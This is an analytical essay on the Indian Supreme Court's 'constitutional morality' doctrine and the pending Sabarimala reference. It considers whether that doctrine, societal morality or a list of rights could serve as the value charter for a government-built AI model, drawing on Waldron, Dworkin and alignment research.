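The Court ruled on the temple a day after *Joseph Shine*. Kerala's temple-entry rules of 1965 allowed temples to exclude women where that was the custom. According to the Supreme Court Observer, the majority held that the custom violated women's own religious freedom under Article 25. They also found that Lord Ayyappa's devotees were not a separate religious denomination and that excluding women was not an essential part of the religion.

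The majority's result depended largely on its finding that the devotees were not a denomination. Equality can limit Article 25 directly, but not Article 26, which protects denominations. The finding therefore let the majority rely on Article 25 without needing constitutional morality.

If the devotees had been a denomination, the meaning of "morality" could have decided the case, and the judges in the majority disagreed about that meaning. Chandrachud read the word in both articles as the constitutional principles of justice, liberty, equality and fraternity. Nariman refused to do this for Article 26 because he thought it would bring in "through the back door" the other fundamental rights, which the framers had left out of that article. This was the one case of the seven where constitutional morality could most plausibly have changed the outcome.

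In her dissent, Malhotra accepted that constitutional morality stands for the moral values underlying the Constitution, including equality. She argued that these values also include the freedom of a sect's followers to practise their faith according to its tenets, and that courts should not test those tenets for logic or rationality. When such values conflict, she argued, judges should read them together so that neither undermines the other.

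Nayak points out that Malhotra never carried out this reconciliation, and that the majority neither answered her nor offered another method. Both criticisms seem fair. Her dissent still matters because earlier judges had written as if the Constitution's values always agreed. She accepted constitutional morality as the standard but reached a different result. She had also voted with her colleagues in *Navtej* and *Joseph Shine* that same month, so her dissent is hard to attribute to a general hostility to rights.

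In the 2026 hearings, Shivam Singh, a lawyer assisting the Court, compared constitutional morality to the spirit of cricket. An umpire can't give a batsman out for poor sportsmanship, because the laws list the ways of getting out. Similarly, Singh thought judges could use constitutional morality to understand how serious a breach is, but could not strike down a law on that basis alone. That reasonably describes most of these judgments, in which the Court could rely on a specific right every time it struck something down.

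### Supriyo, October 2023

Same-sex couples then asked the Supreme Court to let them marry under the Special Marriage Act of 1954, which provides for civil marriage, including between people of different religions. They had some reason for hope because Chandrachud, who had done as much as anyone to develop constitutional morality, was now Chief Justice and led the five-judge bench.

All five judges held that the Constitution contains no unqualified right to marry and that the Court could not rewrite the Special Marriage Act to include same-sex couples. Chandrachud and Justice S. K. Kaul would have required the State to recognise same-sex unions in some form and let the couples adopt jointly. Justices Ravindra Bhat, Hima Kohli and P. S. Narasimha thought only a legislature could create a new legal status. The government undertook to set up a committee on practical entitlements.

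The judges in the majority distinguished between leaving people alone, which the Constitution requires, and building a legal institution for them, which they thought it leaves to elected lawmakers. They did not say that the couples should lose because most Indians disapprove of them. Constitutional morality had helped courts reject a bad reason for punishing people, but it helped the couples much less when they wanted the State to provide something.

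A model trained to side with the minority would have got *Supriyo* wrong, though a developer who had studied only the 2018 cases might reasonably have concluded that constitutional morality means doing so. A parliamentary majority can also invoke constitutional morality when it legislates on a minority's religious practice. Nayak notes that when Parliament made instant divorce by Muslim husbands a crime in 2019, its statement of reasons cited a Supreme Court ruling to support the view that the practice was against constitutional morality.

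### What a model could learn from the phrase

Under the case law, most people's disapproval of someone's conduct is not a reason to limit that person's rights. A bare list of rights might not convey this fairly precise idea, but a charter can state it in a sentence. Developers could also write pairs of answers, one that uses public disapproval as a reason to restrict someone and one that doesn't, and train the model to prefer the second.

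Testing would also be straightforward. Testers could ask the model what rights two men have if they live together, telling it in one version that 20 per cent of Indians disapprove and in another that 80 per cent do. The model should describe the same rights both times. If it followed majority preference, its answer might well change.

The rule doesn't settle a conflict between two rights, which was Malhotra's problem, or determine whether a court or a legislature should act, which divided the judges in *Supriyo*. If a charter required the model to follow "constitutional morality" in general, the model would have to choose between Misra's virtues, Nariman's list and Chandrachud's attitude. A better charter would list the rights, include the rule about disapproval and state which conflicts remain unresolved.

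### The marriage question

None of the seven judgments deals with a parent who wants to stop a daughter from marrying outside her religion, but other rulings do. In *Lata Singh* (2006), the Supreme Court said that parents who dislike an inter-caste or inter-religious marriage may at most cut off social relations with their child, and may not threaten or harm the couple. *Shafin Jahan* (2018) concerned Hadiya, a 24-year-old convert to Islam whose marriage a Kerala court had annulled after her father brought a case. The Supreme Court restored the marriage and treated an adult's choice of partner as part of her personal liberty under Article 21.

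A model can therefore say quite definitely that the parent has no right to stop the daughter from marrying if she is an adult and free to marry under the relevant marriage law. The model should mention the Special Marriage Act and check which state the family lives in, because several states regulate religious conversion connected with marriage. The right to personal liberty is enough to support this answer. *Supriyo* does not change it, since the law already lets a man and a woman of different religions marry.

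*Lata Singh* leaves the parent legally free to attend the wedding, argue against it or never speak to the daughter again. These choices affect a family very differently, and the ruling does not settle which one the model should advise. The Court was setting the limit of what parents may do, and presumably did not mean to recommend cutting off a child. A model trained only on the case law might offer estrangement as an option simply because it is lawful. Good advice has to draw on something besides case law, such as ordinary knowledge of what estrangement does to people.

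### The couple question

Two men may live as a couple without committing a crime, and the penal code that replaced the old one in 2024 has no equivalent of Section 377. But two men cannot marry each other, and no general law gives them a civil union.

But the user asked whether it is *wrong*. Judges who forbid the State to punish conduct have not said that everyone must approve of it. A user who objects on religious grounds also has freedom of conscience.

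The State is more constrained than the user in what it can say. In *Naz*, the High Court said it would be against constitutional morality to "stigmatise" gay people for their orientation, not only to criminalise them. The case concerned a criminal law, so applying this to a chatbot is an inference, though it seems sound. A ministry's model that answered "yes, it is wrong" would be expressing official disapproval of a class of citizens. It is less clear whether the model should answer "no, it isn't". Chandrachud's account of citizens' attitudes would support that answer, while Nariman's gives grounds for explaining the couple's rights and saying no more.

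The question is harder if the user owns a café and asks whether to turn the two men away. The High Court thought that Article 15(2), which covers access to shops and restaurants, forbids one citizen from discriminating against another on grounds of sexual orientation. But the case was about a criminal statute, so a careful model would describe the court's view as a strong argument against turning the men away, not as a settled rule for café owners.

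### The temple question

In 2018, a Supreme Court majority held that women may enter the Sabarimala temple. The reasons for that result are disputed, and the nine-judge reference on the meaning of "morality" is still undecided.

A woman of 30 who asks whether she can go also needs to know how the judgment was enforced, because if she is told only the legal position, she could walk into a hostile crowd. Nayak records that Kerala's government first tried to enforce the judgment, then quickly backtracked when the public opposed it.

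While the reference is pending, a ministry's model has no good basis to present either side's view of morality as India's settled position. It can report the 2018 holding and explain Malhotra's dissent. If the woman is a devotee and wants to know whether she *should* go, the judgments help very little, because they don't determine what her faith requires. The majority protected her freedom to enter, and Malhotra defended believers' freedom to keep a custom that many women among them also observe.

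## The case against the doctrine and the replies

As of 5 December 2026, the nine judges who heard the Sabarimala reference have not ruled, so nobody can yet say whether constitutional morality will survive as a legal standard. The 2018 judgments remain in force. Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026) reported in October that Nagarathna had begun writing and that her colleagues were free to write separately, so the judges may give more than one answer. According to Bar & Bench, she later hinted that the ruling would come by 18 December, during a case about whether the Knanaya Catholic community may expel members who marry outside it, which is close to the marriage question.

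Solicitor General Tushar Mehta put the government's case on 8 April 2026. He argued that the phrase is not in the Constitution, that its meaning changes from judge to judge, and that "morality" in Article 25 means the morality of society. He also said that rulings resting on the doctrine are "not good law". (The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta, who also criticises the doctrine, has a very different view of it.)

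### What "not good law" would change

The government does not want to reverse every result. NDTV reports that the government's written submissions accept striking down the adultery offence on the basis of Article 14, the equality guarantee, and object only to the reasoning in *Joseph Shine*, the ruling that did so. Deccan Herald reports that Tushar Mehta made a similar complaint in court about *Navtej Singh Johar*, the ruling that decriminalised gay sex.

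In common-law countries such as India, the reasoning needed to reach a judgment's result binds later courts, while the judges' other remarks carry less weight. Justice Joymalya Bagchi used this distinction at the hearing, saying that *Joseph Shine* was decided on the ground of sex discrimination because the old law treated women as property. If he is right, the Court could reject the passages on constitutional morality without changing the result.

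The Wire warns that retiring the doctrine would reopen decided cases and encourage legislatures to reverse them. This seems unlikely for the adultery ruling, since the government concedes the result. The worry is more serious for the temple ruling, because petitions to review it are still pending and the meaning of "morality" could affect them.

Tushar Mehta also objected to the judges' sources. In *Joseph Shine*, Justice Chandrachud had quoted "Feminist Legal Methods", a Harvard Law Review article by the American scholar Katharine Bartlett. Under Article 141, the law the Supreme Court declares binds every other court in India. Mehta argued that the quotation had therefore turned one academic's theory into law for 1.4 billion people. Chief Justice Surya Kant had some sympathy and complained that judges had treated another American scholar like a "second Ambedkar". But the Supreme Court Observer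 reports that he said such writings are viewpoints, not binding law.

A model trained on whole judgments may not learn, as lawyers do, to separate a holding from a quotation. A developer who uses judgments as examples of Indian values would have to mark which passages decided the case. Otherwise the model could treat Bartlett's article and the Court's ruling as equally authoritative.

### The phrase is not in the text

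Tushar Mehta is right that the Constitution does not contain the words "constitutional morality". The late legal scholar M. P. Singh defended the idea, but even he found, in *Observing constitutional morality*, that it lay dormant for the rest of the twentieth century after the Constituent Assembly discussed it.

The government also has a reasonable historical argument. Tushar Mehta told the Court that Ambedkar's 1948 speech was about how office-holders behave, for example whether an official facing criminal charges should resign. That reading is too narrow, since Ambedkar wanted citizens to acquire constitutional morality too, but it is no further from his meaning than the judges' use of the phrase. The Leaflet's *Should 'Constitutional Morality' be discarded?* (2026) answers the government by drawing on Singh, the legal scholar Upendra Baxi and Chandrachud. It accepts that the meaning has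 "evolved considerably" and quotes Singh's description of constitutional morality as the "guiding spirit" of the transformation the Constitution is meant to bring about. This defends the newer meaning but largely gives up the claim that it came from Ambedkar.

K. K. Venugopal attacked the doctrine in late 2018, when he was Attorney General, the government's most senior lawyer. Baxi's *A Dangerous Precedent?* quotes him as saying that its use could be "very, very dangerous" and that he hoped it would die. Venugopal thought the doctrine might turn the Supreme Court into a third chamber of Parliament, as Jawaharlal Nehru had feared. India Legal's *IS THE CONSTITUTION MORAL?* adds that he saw a threat to the separation of powers and to the legislature's right to make laws.

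Baxi asked in reply whether this attack also threatened the "basic structure", the doctrine from the 1973 *Kesavananda* case under which Parliament may not amend the Constitution's essential features. The comparison is a good one because the words "basic structure" are not in the text either, and the doctrine gives judges a greater power, since they can use it to strike down amendments as well as ordinary laws. Anyone who rejects constitutional morality because judges invented it has to explain why the basic structure doctrine should survive.

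But the comparison does not supply the limit that Venugopal thought was missing, because both doctrines could share the same fault. Senior Advocate Rajeev Dhavan came closer to supplying one in May 2026. According to the Supreme Court Observer, he argued that even the basic structure needs a link to a specific provision, because ideas such as secularism and democracy are broad and undefined. He concluded that constitutional morality cannot on its own defeat a claim of religious freedom.

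### A tool or a test

The two sides are closer on this point than the government's rhetoric suggests. Justice Nagarathna said that judges cannot strike down legislation for violating constitutional morality, but can do so if it violates the fundamental rights in Part III or exceeds the legislature's powers (LiveLaw). She also said that judges could not discard the doctrine wholesale.

Raju Ramachandran, who defended the doctrine in May, accepted the same limit. He represented reformers who oppose excommunication in the Dawoodi Bohra community, a Muslim denomination. In LiveLaw's *Majoritarian Notions Will Prevail* (2026), he described constitutional morality as a tool for interpreting fundamental rights, not a test that a law can fail. He was willing to call it the "ethos" or the "conscience" of the Constitution instead.

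This agreement does not settle the question before the nine judges. Articles 25 and 26 contain the word "morality", so a judge has to give it some meaning. Bagchi pressed Ramachandran on this in an exchange that LiveLaw recorded. He said that if constitutional morality cannot be used to test legislation or religion, it may be the wrong term for "morality" in those articles.

Ramachandran had just asked the bench not to get held up by terminology, which doesn't really answer the point. A better reply is that the framers made religious freedom subject to morality. A judge who reads "morality" as equality, liberty and dignity is interpreting a limit the framers wrote, and needs no extra ground of review. The dispute is then whether that reading is correct. Justice Nariman's "back door" objection of 2018 still counts against that reading for Article 26.

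### Does the meaning change from judge to judge?

The government's strongest objection is that the doctrine is vague. Verdictum's *Not A Valid Ground For Judicial Review* quotes Tushar Mehta as saying that what counts as constitutional morality for one judge "may perhaps not be so for another Judge". He wanted courts to stop testing laws or official acts against any concept that vague.

The record partly supports him. In *Navtej Singh Johar*, three judges each gave the phrase a different meaning. The 2018 temple majority also split over "morality", as Dhavan reminded the nine judges (LiveLaw). Justice Khanwilkar was in that majority, then joined the 2019 majority that referred the questions to a larger bench. Dhavan called this a change of mind, although a vote to refer questions need not show a new view of morality.

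However, the judges in *Navtej Singh Johar* all reached the same result. A phrase with varying meanings does less harm when a specific right decides the case anyway.

The term "constitutional morality" is both ambiguous and vague, and the ambiguity is easier to fix. Kumar separates three uses of the term, which can refer to constitutional forms, the Constitution's moral content or the conventions of office. A judge or a charter writer can remove the ambiguity by saying which one they mean. The term would still be vague, because two people who both mean "the Constitution's moral content" can disagree about whether it requires the Sabarimala temple to admit a woman of 30.

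The Wire replies that the same charge would count against standards nobody proposes to abolish, since judges also differ over what is arbitrary under Article 14 or reasonable under Article 19. Tushar Mehta himself relied on one of these standards when he said the Court could have struck down the adultery law as arbitrary and discriminatory.

Still, decades of cases have given "arbitrary" and "reasonable" more structure than constitutional morality has. The Wire concedes that the 2018 temple majority described social opinion as "mob morality" and did little to develop the idea of constitutional morality. It concludes that judges should use the doctrine with more discipline. That is fair, but discipline would mean tying the phrase to particular rights each time, and the decisions would then rest mostly on those rights.

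A later essay, The Leaflet's *If Sabarimala Falls, It Will Not Fall Alone*, defends the doctrine by arguing that constitutional values endure while judges develop their understanding of how to apply them. That may well be the right way to run a constitution, but it is less helpful as a specification for a model, because the people who score the model's answers need to agree on how to apply the values, and agreeing on the values' names doesn't ensure that.

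Pratap Bhanu Mehta is the most useful critic here because he rejects both sides' claims. In *A modest plea for constitutional morality*, Mehta (2026) repeats his long-held view that constitutional morality is not a standard by which judges can decide cases. But he thinks "societal morality" is emptier. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a "trouser term", a word that gets its meaning only from whatever it is set against. The government makes this criticism of constitutional morality, and Mehta applies it to societal morality.

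His reason is that constitutional morality at least suggests which questions to ask. In the temple case, these include how to reconcile liberty and equality with an institution's autonomy, and when a practice burdens some members so much that it damages their equal standing as citizens. He argues that appealing to societal morality prevents this inquiry by shielding the practice from scrutiny.

He also says the government makes its critique in bad faith. Even if that is true, the critique could still be sound. He is also a little too quick to treat social morality as a refusal to reason. Devotees who defend the Sabarimala custom give reasons based on the nature of the deity and the discipline of the pilgrimage, and Justice Malhotra, in her dissent, took believers' freedom to keep such customs seriously.

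### Which society does "societal morality" mean?

The government's preferred standard, public morality, faces the same test, and the first difficulty is deciding whose morality counts. During the hearing, Nagarathna described public morality as the view of "the followers", the people who practise the religion (LiveLaw). Tushar Mehta spoke more broadly of the shared values of society, a definition that leads to nearly opposite rules.

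If society means the whole country, the limit in Article 25 gives the majority power over everyone else's religion. Ramachandran mainly argued that the State could then restrict religious freedoms on majoritarian grounds with no basis in the text. If most Indians came to regard a small sect's burial rites as disgusting, the State could cite morality to restrict them, and the sect would have to persuade a court that the country was not disgusted, or not disgusted enough to justify the restriction. This result is odd because the government offers its reading as a protection for faith.

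If society means the followers, a small sect is much safer, but the limit would restrict almost nothing, because people who keep a practice rarely think it immoral. The followers may also disagree among themselves. Ramachandran's clients are Dawoodi Bohras who object to Bohra excommunication, and some of the women who want to enter Sabarimala are devotees of its deity. A judge would have to decide whether such people count as followers and whether a majority of the faithful can overrule them.

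According to Verdictum, Bagchi suggested that constitutional morality should govern secular life and that societal morality, informed by religious philosophy and culture, should govern religion. (The Leaflet attributes a similar remark to Tushar Mehta, but other reports of the hearing suggest that the idea came from Bagchi.) This division has some appeal for the temple question, which is plainly about worship, but the marriage question is both secular and religious. A daughter's civil marriage is a secular legal act, her parent's objection is religious, and if the family's church expels her, the expulsion is a religious act that affects the rest of her life. The Knanaya case is a real example of this problem.

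Another reply is that the two moralities do not differ. Shadan Farasat, appearing for two professors from Scheduled Castes who had married across caste lines, argued that the people of India gave themselves justice, liberty, equality and fraternity in the Preamble, so these values are necessarily part of public morality. Verdictum attributes a similar argument to Tushar Mehta, but the wording in LiveLaw (2026) reads like a passage from a judgment, which he was probably reading out to criticise.

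The argument makes the two standards agree by definition, whatever people think. Farasat seems to have recognised the problem, because he went on to say that constitutional morality must prevail where it conflicts with social prejudice, and they could not conflict if they were the same thing.

One serious argument for societal morality is that it can restrain officials, who may be more prudish than the people they govern. A. M. Singhvi read the nine judges a passage from a case about dance bars in Maharashtra, in which the Supreme Court said that the State may not force its own notion of morality on a society that does not find a practice immoral. A ministry that builds a model needs the same restraint. If an official dislikes dating apps and has the model scold everyone who asks about them, the scolding may have no support in either the Constitution or public opinion. But the Court added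 that a law imposing morality must also satisfy the Constitution, so it treated societal morality as an extra limit on the State, not a replacement for rights.

### Who would report society's morality to a court?

Judges would also need some way to find out what society thinks. The hearings produced several candidates, none of them reliable.

Tushar Mehta told the Court that in a democracy the majority's will prevails because the majority passes the laws. Justice Ahsanuddin Amanullah replied that a law passed by a majority does not necessarily express a majoritarian view. But Mehta also said that the mob or the majority "simply cannot" prevail in India, because the Constitution's own provisions prevent it. He objected to having a further doctrine for the same purpose.

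Statutes are a poor guide to public opinion anyway. The Sabarimala exclusion rested on a rule Kerala made in 1965, and sixty years later nobody can assume it still reflects what Keralites believe. At the 2026 hearings the state's own lawyer, Jaideep Gupta, argued that excluding people from worship violates Article 25.

Lawyers are no better placed to report what the majority thinks. Tushar Mehta called the case a conflict between a "silent majority" and a "vocal minority", but someone has to guess what a silent majority thinks. The Court received more than 50 petitions to review the 2018 ruling, from groups including the National Ayyappa Devotees (Women's) Association and the Nair Service Society, which represents a Kerala caste community. The petitions are evidence that many organised people care about the custom, but not of how many other devotees, or other women, agree with them.

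Farasat cited a 2025 survey that recorded opposition to inter-caste and inter-religious marriage to argue that prevailing attitudes may often be prejudice. According to the Supreme Court Observer, the Chief Justice warned against surveys "tailored" to an academic agenda and said that parents, grandparents and young people might answer differently. Nagarathna asked why prejudice should matter at all, since everyone has a right to marry the person they choose.

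Surya Kant's worry about tailored surveys is reasonable, but a court can hardly enforce societal morality without measuring it. His remark about the generations is a stronger objection to using societal morality as the standard than to surveys. If grandparents and grandchildren disagree about inter-caste marriage, a good survey will show it, and a judge then has no single societal morality to apply on the subject. Nagarathna's question bears directly on the worried parent from the marriage question. She is among the judges most doubtful about constitutional morality, yet she thought an individual right settled the matter without the doctrine or a poll.

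Without surveys, judges would have to rely on their own sense of society. They did some of this at the hearings. The Chief Justice said that practices which "shock the conscience" of the Court, such as human sacrifice, need no elaborate doctrine. That is easy to accept for human sacrifice, which almost everyone condemns. Nagarathna said that Indians no longer consider some things immoral that they once did, and she objected to calling the standards of the 1950s narrow-minded. Another judge of the same age might remember those standards differently. If judges consult their own experience to find society's morality, their answers will vary from judge to judge, which is the government's objection to constitutional morality.

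Indira Jaising, who represented two women seeking entry to the temple, raised an objection to the standard that would apply even if a court could measure it. She told the bench that "the public can be full of prejudice" (Supreme Court Observer). The day before the hearings ended, the Court observed that majoritarianism cannot trump constitutionalism, according to Bar & Bench's *Sabarimala reference hearing*. Remarks at a hearing don't bind the judges who make them, and this one could fit either reading of "morality".

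The charge that constitutional morality is vague therefore gives the government no reason to prefer societal morality. Constitutional morality is based on a text, a finite list of rights, and published judgments that a critic can check. Societal morality has none of these. If someone specifies a population and a method of asking it, societal morality becomes majority preference, which can be more exact than anything the judges have said about constitutional morality. But neither "constitutional morality" nor "societal morality" is precise enough to use on its own.

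### What vagueness becomes in training

Courts can tolerate vague standards because they have ways of handling disagreement. Malhotra published her dissent in 2018, the losing side asked for a review, and nine judges eventually heard the arguments. The process has taken more than eight years and is not finished, which is hard on a woman who wanted to make the pilgrimage in 2018. But anyone can read what each judge thought and why, and a later bench can say that an earlier one was wrong.

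Training a model includes none of this unless the developers add it. A charter might tell a judging model to prefer "the answer that better respects constitutional morality". If a woman of 30 asks whether she should go to Sabarimala, one draft answer might encourage her to exercise her right, and another might suggest that she respect the custom while the case is pending. The judging model picks one, and the developers use its choice to adjust the model being trained. They may never read any explanation given for the choice. After thousands of such choices, the trained model leans towards Chandrachud's view or Malhotra's, although nobody at the ministry decided which was right.

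Somebody did make the choice, in the sense that it followed from the wording of the charter and the judging model the developers selected, but they gave no reasons for it. The woman sees only the finished answer, so she can't find out that the developers could have trained the model to say something else, and she has nowhere to appeal.

Writing "societal morality" into the charter would still leave the gap that K. T. Shah saw in the word "morality". The state would be relying on a few hundred scorers whom a contractor happened to hire, or on a judging model that may have learned about India largely from foreign websites, to represent the morality of 1.4 billion people. The Chief Justice's suspicion of tailored surveys would apply more strongly to both, because surveyors at least publish their questions.

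A chatbot can't jail anyone or open a temple, so vagueness in a single answer matters less than vagueness in a court ruling. But a public model gives its answer to everyone who asks, and people who would argue with a judge's opinion they read in a newspaper may not notice a slight bias in a conversation about their own family.

Dhavan, Ramachandran and Nagarathna would all stop judges from using constitutional morality on its own to defeat a law or a religious claim. A ministry could write a similar rule into the model's charter. A scorer who marks an answer down for breaching constitutional morality would have to name the right the answer neglects, and one who marks it down for offending society would have to name the population and the survey. Scorers who can't meet either condition would record the question as contested, and the model would learn to explain the disagreement.

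The charter could also include Pratap Bhanu Mehta's questions. Even if scorers never agree on whether the woman should go to the temple, they can probably agree on whether an answer considered both her equal standing and the temple's autonomy.

The ministry could then measure how vague each phrase is by giving two separate panels the same instruction and the same few hundred pairs of answers, and counting how often the panels prefer the same answer. Panels choosing at random would agree about half the time, so a rate of 55 per cent would mean that the instruction gave them very little guidance. Running the test with "constitutional morality", "societal morality" and a plain list of rights would show which wording leaves the least to the scorers' own judgment.

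High agreement would not prove that the scorers had understood the Constitution. Lawyers from the same few colleges might agree because they share opinions that the charter never mentions. Agreement would mean much only if the panels differed in religion, region, caste, sex and age. On the temple question they might well disagree under all three wordings, since nine Supreme Court judges have needed more than six months to decide what one word in Article 25 means.

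## Who has the right to set a public model's values

Even if the ministry removed the vagueness and every panel of scorers agreed, a citizen who disliked the model's answers could still ask who gave these people the right to choose them. Political theorists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether judges should be able to overrule laws that an elected majority has passed. Supporters of both value targets can borrow arguments from that debate, though some of those arguments don't work here.

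### The case for legislatures

Probably the most careful case for leaving questions of rights to majorities comes from Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects to courts that can refuse to apply a statute because they think it violates rights. In outline, he argues:

1. People who sincerely care about rights disagree about what rights require. A bill of rights bears on these disagreements but does not settle them.
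2. On some of these questions, society needs a single answer so that people can act together.
3. A citizen on the losing side can fairly ask why those people decided and not her, and why the deciders who agreed with her did not count for more.
4. A legislature can answer her. She had an equal vote in choosing its members, and majority voting gives every opinion as much weight as equality allows.
5. A court has a much weaker answer. Its judges represent nobody, yet they also settle their disagreements by counting votes.
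6. Courts are not clearly better at finding out what rights people have, so nothing makes up for the unfairness.

He concludes that legislatures should have the last word if four conditions hold. The society must have a fairly elected legislature that deliberates, and independent courts, both working reasonably well. Most people must be committed to individual and minority rights, and they must disagree about those rights in good faith. The argument fails if any condition is not met, although that alone doesn't show that judges should decide.

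Step 6 is the easiest to doubt. Waldron's main evidence is a comparison between the House of Commons debate on abortion in 1966 and the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*. Members of the Commons filled about a hundred pages of the record with arguments about the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women, and even opponents of the bill praised the way colleagues had listened. The *Roe* opinion was fifty pages long but had only a few paragraphs on the moral questions. Waldron thinks judges dwell on text and precedent because they worry about their own authority.

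One good debate, held without party discipline, is weak evidence about legislatures in general. But the complaint about courts does fit the Sabarimala reference, which involved a long argument over the word "morality". A model trained on constitutional text could learn the same habit and answer the worried parent with a paragraph about dignity that hardly mentions the daughter.

### Whether the argument supports a poll

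A ministry might want to use Waldron's argument to justify training its model on a survey, or on a dataset of people's choices between pairs of answers. Most of the argument doesn't carry over. Waldron defends an assembly whose members argue in public, take a bill through several stages and then face the voters. People who answer a survey need not listen to anyone who disagrees, and nobody can remove them if they choose badly. (There are also technical problems in combining many people's rankings into one.)

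If the survey used a random sample, the ministry can at least respond to the losing citizen's complaints in step 3 by telling her that she had the same chance as anyone else of taking part. It can't say that about a preference dataset if a contractor hired whoever was available.

The people who took part also didn't know what they were deciding. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, imagine a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people can debate a stated policy before voting on it. If they instead judge hundreds of imaginary patients and a machine learns from their judgments, they can't know which policy it will learn or how their own answers will affect that policy.

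Schuster and Kilov think charter training has the same problem, even if the public has debated and voted on the charter, because training turns the principles into behaviour that nobody voted on. Taken alone, this argument would also count against ordinary statutes, since voters can't foresee how officials will apply them. Schuster and Kilov partly accept this. They argue that people have reason to accept the decisions of unelected officials if elected bodies oversee the institution and the officials can give reasonable justifications that people can contest. They recommend the same two requirements for AI.

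A footnote in Waldron's article raises another difficulty for preference training. He accepts, at Dworkin's prompting, that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote on a general rule, such as whether to draw straws. Scorers in preference training usually judge particular answers to particular people. Asking a thousand strangers what this parent should do about this daughter therefore resembles voting on which passenger goes overboard. A survey about general rules would be closer to what Waldron defends.

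Waldron's argument supports a charter that Parliament debates, passes and can amend. It doesn't protect a charter that a ministry writes by itself, because Waldron objects to judicial review of legislation but accepts that courts may hold the executive to the law. A ministry therefore couldn't use his argument to object if a judge tested its chatbot against the equality guarantee.

### Precommitment and standing minorities

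Defenders of entrenchment often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. In their view, a people that expects to be tempted binds itself in advance, and judges only enforce that decision. Waldron replies that a society that adopts a right has not committed itself to any particular view of what the right requires, so judges who pick one view are not enforcing an earlier decision. He adds that Ulysses was guarding against a fit of madness, whereas later citizens may have changed their minds for good reasons.

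This weakens the case for training a model on constitutional morality more for some provisions than for others. India committed itself specifically against untouchability in Article 17, and a model could hold to that however public opinion changed. India made no comparable commitment about what "morality" means in Article 25. The comparison with Ulysses is also strained, because he chose to be bound, while most Indians had no vote in choosing the Assembly that wrote the constitution.

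Precommitment works better as a restraint on the ministry than on the public. A government could fix its model's charter well before an election and make it hard to change quickly. This would guard against a real lapse of principle, because an official who rewrites the system prompt a week before polling day is probably reacting to the election rather than acting on a changed view of justice.

Waldron concedes more to the argument from minorities. He accepts that majority voting may fail a "discrete and insular" minority, a phrase from a footnote in a 1938 US Supreme Court opinion. He takes the phrase to mean a group so cut off from everyone else that it can't build coalitions. But he distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about, and he worries about a tyranny of the majority mainly when they are the same people.

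The three questions come out differently on this test:

- **The couple question** is closest to his exception. Gay people are a small minority, and India's Parliament left Section 377 alone until judges acted in 2018. Britain's Parliament had legalised gay sex in the 1960s, with no court ordering it to.
- **The temple question** looks more like the ordinary disagreement he has in mind, because women are on both sides of it.
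- **The marriage question** is somewhere in between. Almost any family could have a daughter who wants to marry out, but some of the opposition comes from prejudice against a particular religion or caste.

Even for the couple question, the case for judges depends on who sympathises with the minority. Waldron points out that judges help only if sympathy is strongest among elites and judges can act on it more safely than politicians can. Kerala's retreat over Sabarimala supports the point about safety, since an elected government gave way to public anger that could not have removed a judge. But judges may not be sympathetic, as when two of them restored the ban on gay sex in *Koushal*.

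### Equal votes and equal status

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that rights limit democracy. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), he distinguishes two kinds of collective action. Statistical action is only the sum of what individuals do, as when currency traders push up the yen without meaning to do anything together. Communal action requires individuals to mean to contribute to a joint performance, as musicians do when an orchestra plays a symphony. Dworkin sees democracy as a form of communal action in which citizens share responsibility for what the community does but each keep their own judgment.

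So a person must really be a member of the community before its majority can bind her. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron sets out two conditions of membership from Dworkin's later work. Others must take her interests seriously, and the community must not dictate her fundamental ethical convictions. Rights that secure these conditions help make majority rule legitimate, so enforcing them does not make the community less democratic.

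Dworkin's view protects more than John Hart Ely's. Ely, an American constitutional scholar, defended judicial review mainly where it keeps the political process fair. In his view, gay people who lose in a fair political process have no specifically democratic complaint, but Dworkin thinks they do if the law treats them with contempt, even though they could all vote.

Waldron replies that no society meets Dworkin's test if it requires everyone to hold the correct view of everyone else's rights. If it requires only that people try in good faith to work out what those rights are, a society that satisfies Waldron's own conditions already passes. He adds that a decision about democracy still needs a fair procedure. If a body that excluded women settled the rules of democracy, women could object to the procedure even if they liked the result.

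Waldron seems right that Dworkin has not shown who should decide. Dworkin says that democracy neither requires nor forbids giving judges the last word. But his argument limits what a decision may contain, whoever makes it. A charter that required a model to describe gay citizens as degenerate would be wrong on this view even if Parliament had passed it unanimously.

*Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy* faults Dworkin for looking only at voting and overlooking the democratic value of representative assemblies, which again favours Parliament over a poll. *Democracy and Judicial Review* answers Waldron that courts are worth having even if judges decide no better than legislators, because they let individuals assert their rights against the government much as they do against each other. Someone insulted by the ministry's chatbot would need somewhere to take the complaint, since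 a vote in four years' time would do little to address it.

Neither philosopher offers much support for following majority preference if that means survey results. One of Dworkin's examples of merely statistical action is the claim that the Canadian people want a more interventionist economic policy, which is the kind of finding pollsters report.

### Alignment as a fair process

AI researchers have reached a similar position from the technical side. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles and build them in.

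Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, use this idea to criticise two common targets for AI systems: doing what the user intends, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance across varied settings and too little weight to the need to justify a system's behaviour to the other people it affects. In the marriage question, the parent is the user, but the daughter may bear the consequences. A model that simply served the parent's intentions would help stop the wedding. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align models with principles produced by a fair process.

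Calling for a fair process to set the model's values moves the dispute to which processes are fair. The Constituent Assembly deliberated at length but had a narrow mandate. A good survey represents the whole population proportionally but involves no deliberation. The call for fairness does not by itself show which of these faults is worse.

One candidate is the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this method with 2,508 participants. Compared with people who knew their position, those behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did.

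For the marriage question, participants could choose a rule for the model's advice without knowing whether they would be the parent or the daughter. I expect few would then let the parent forbid the match, but this is a guess.

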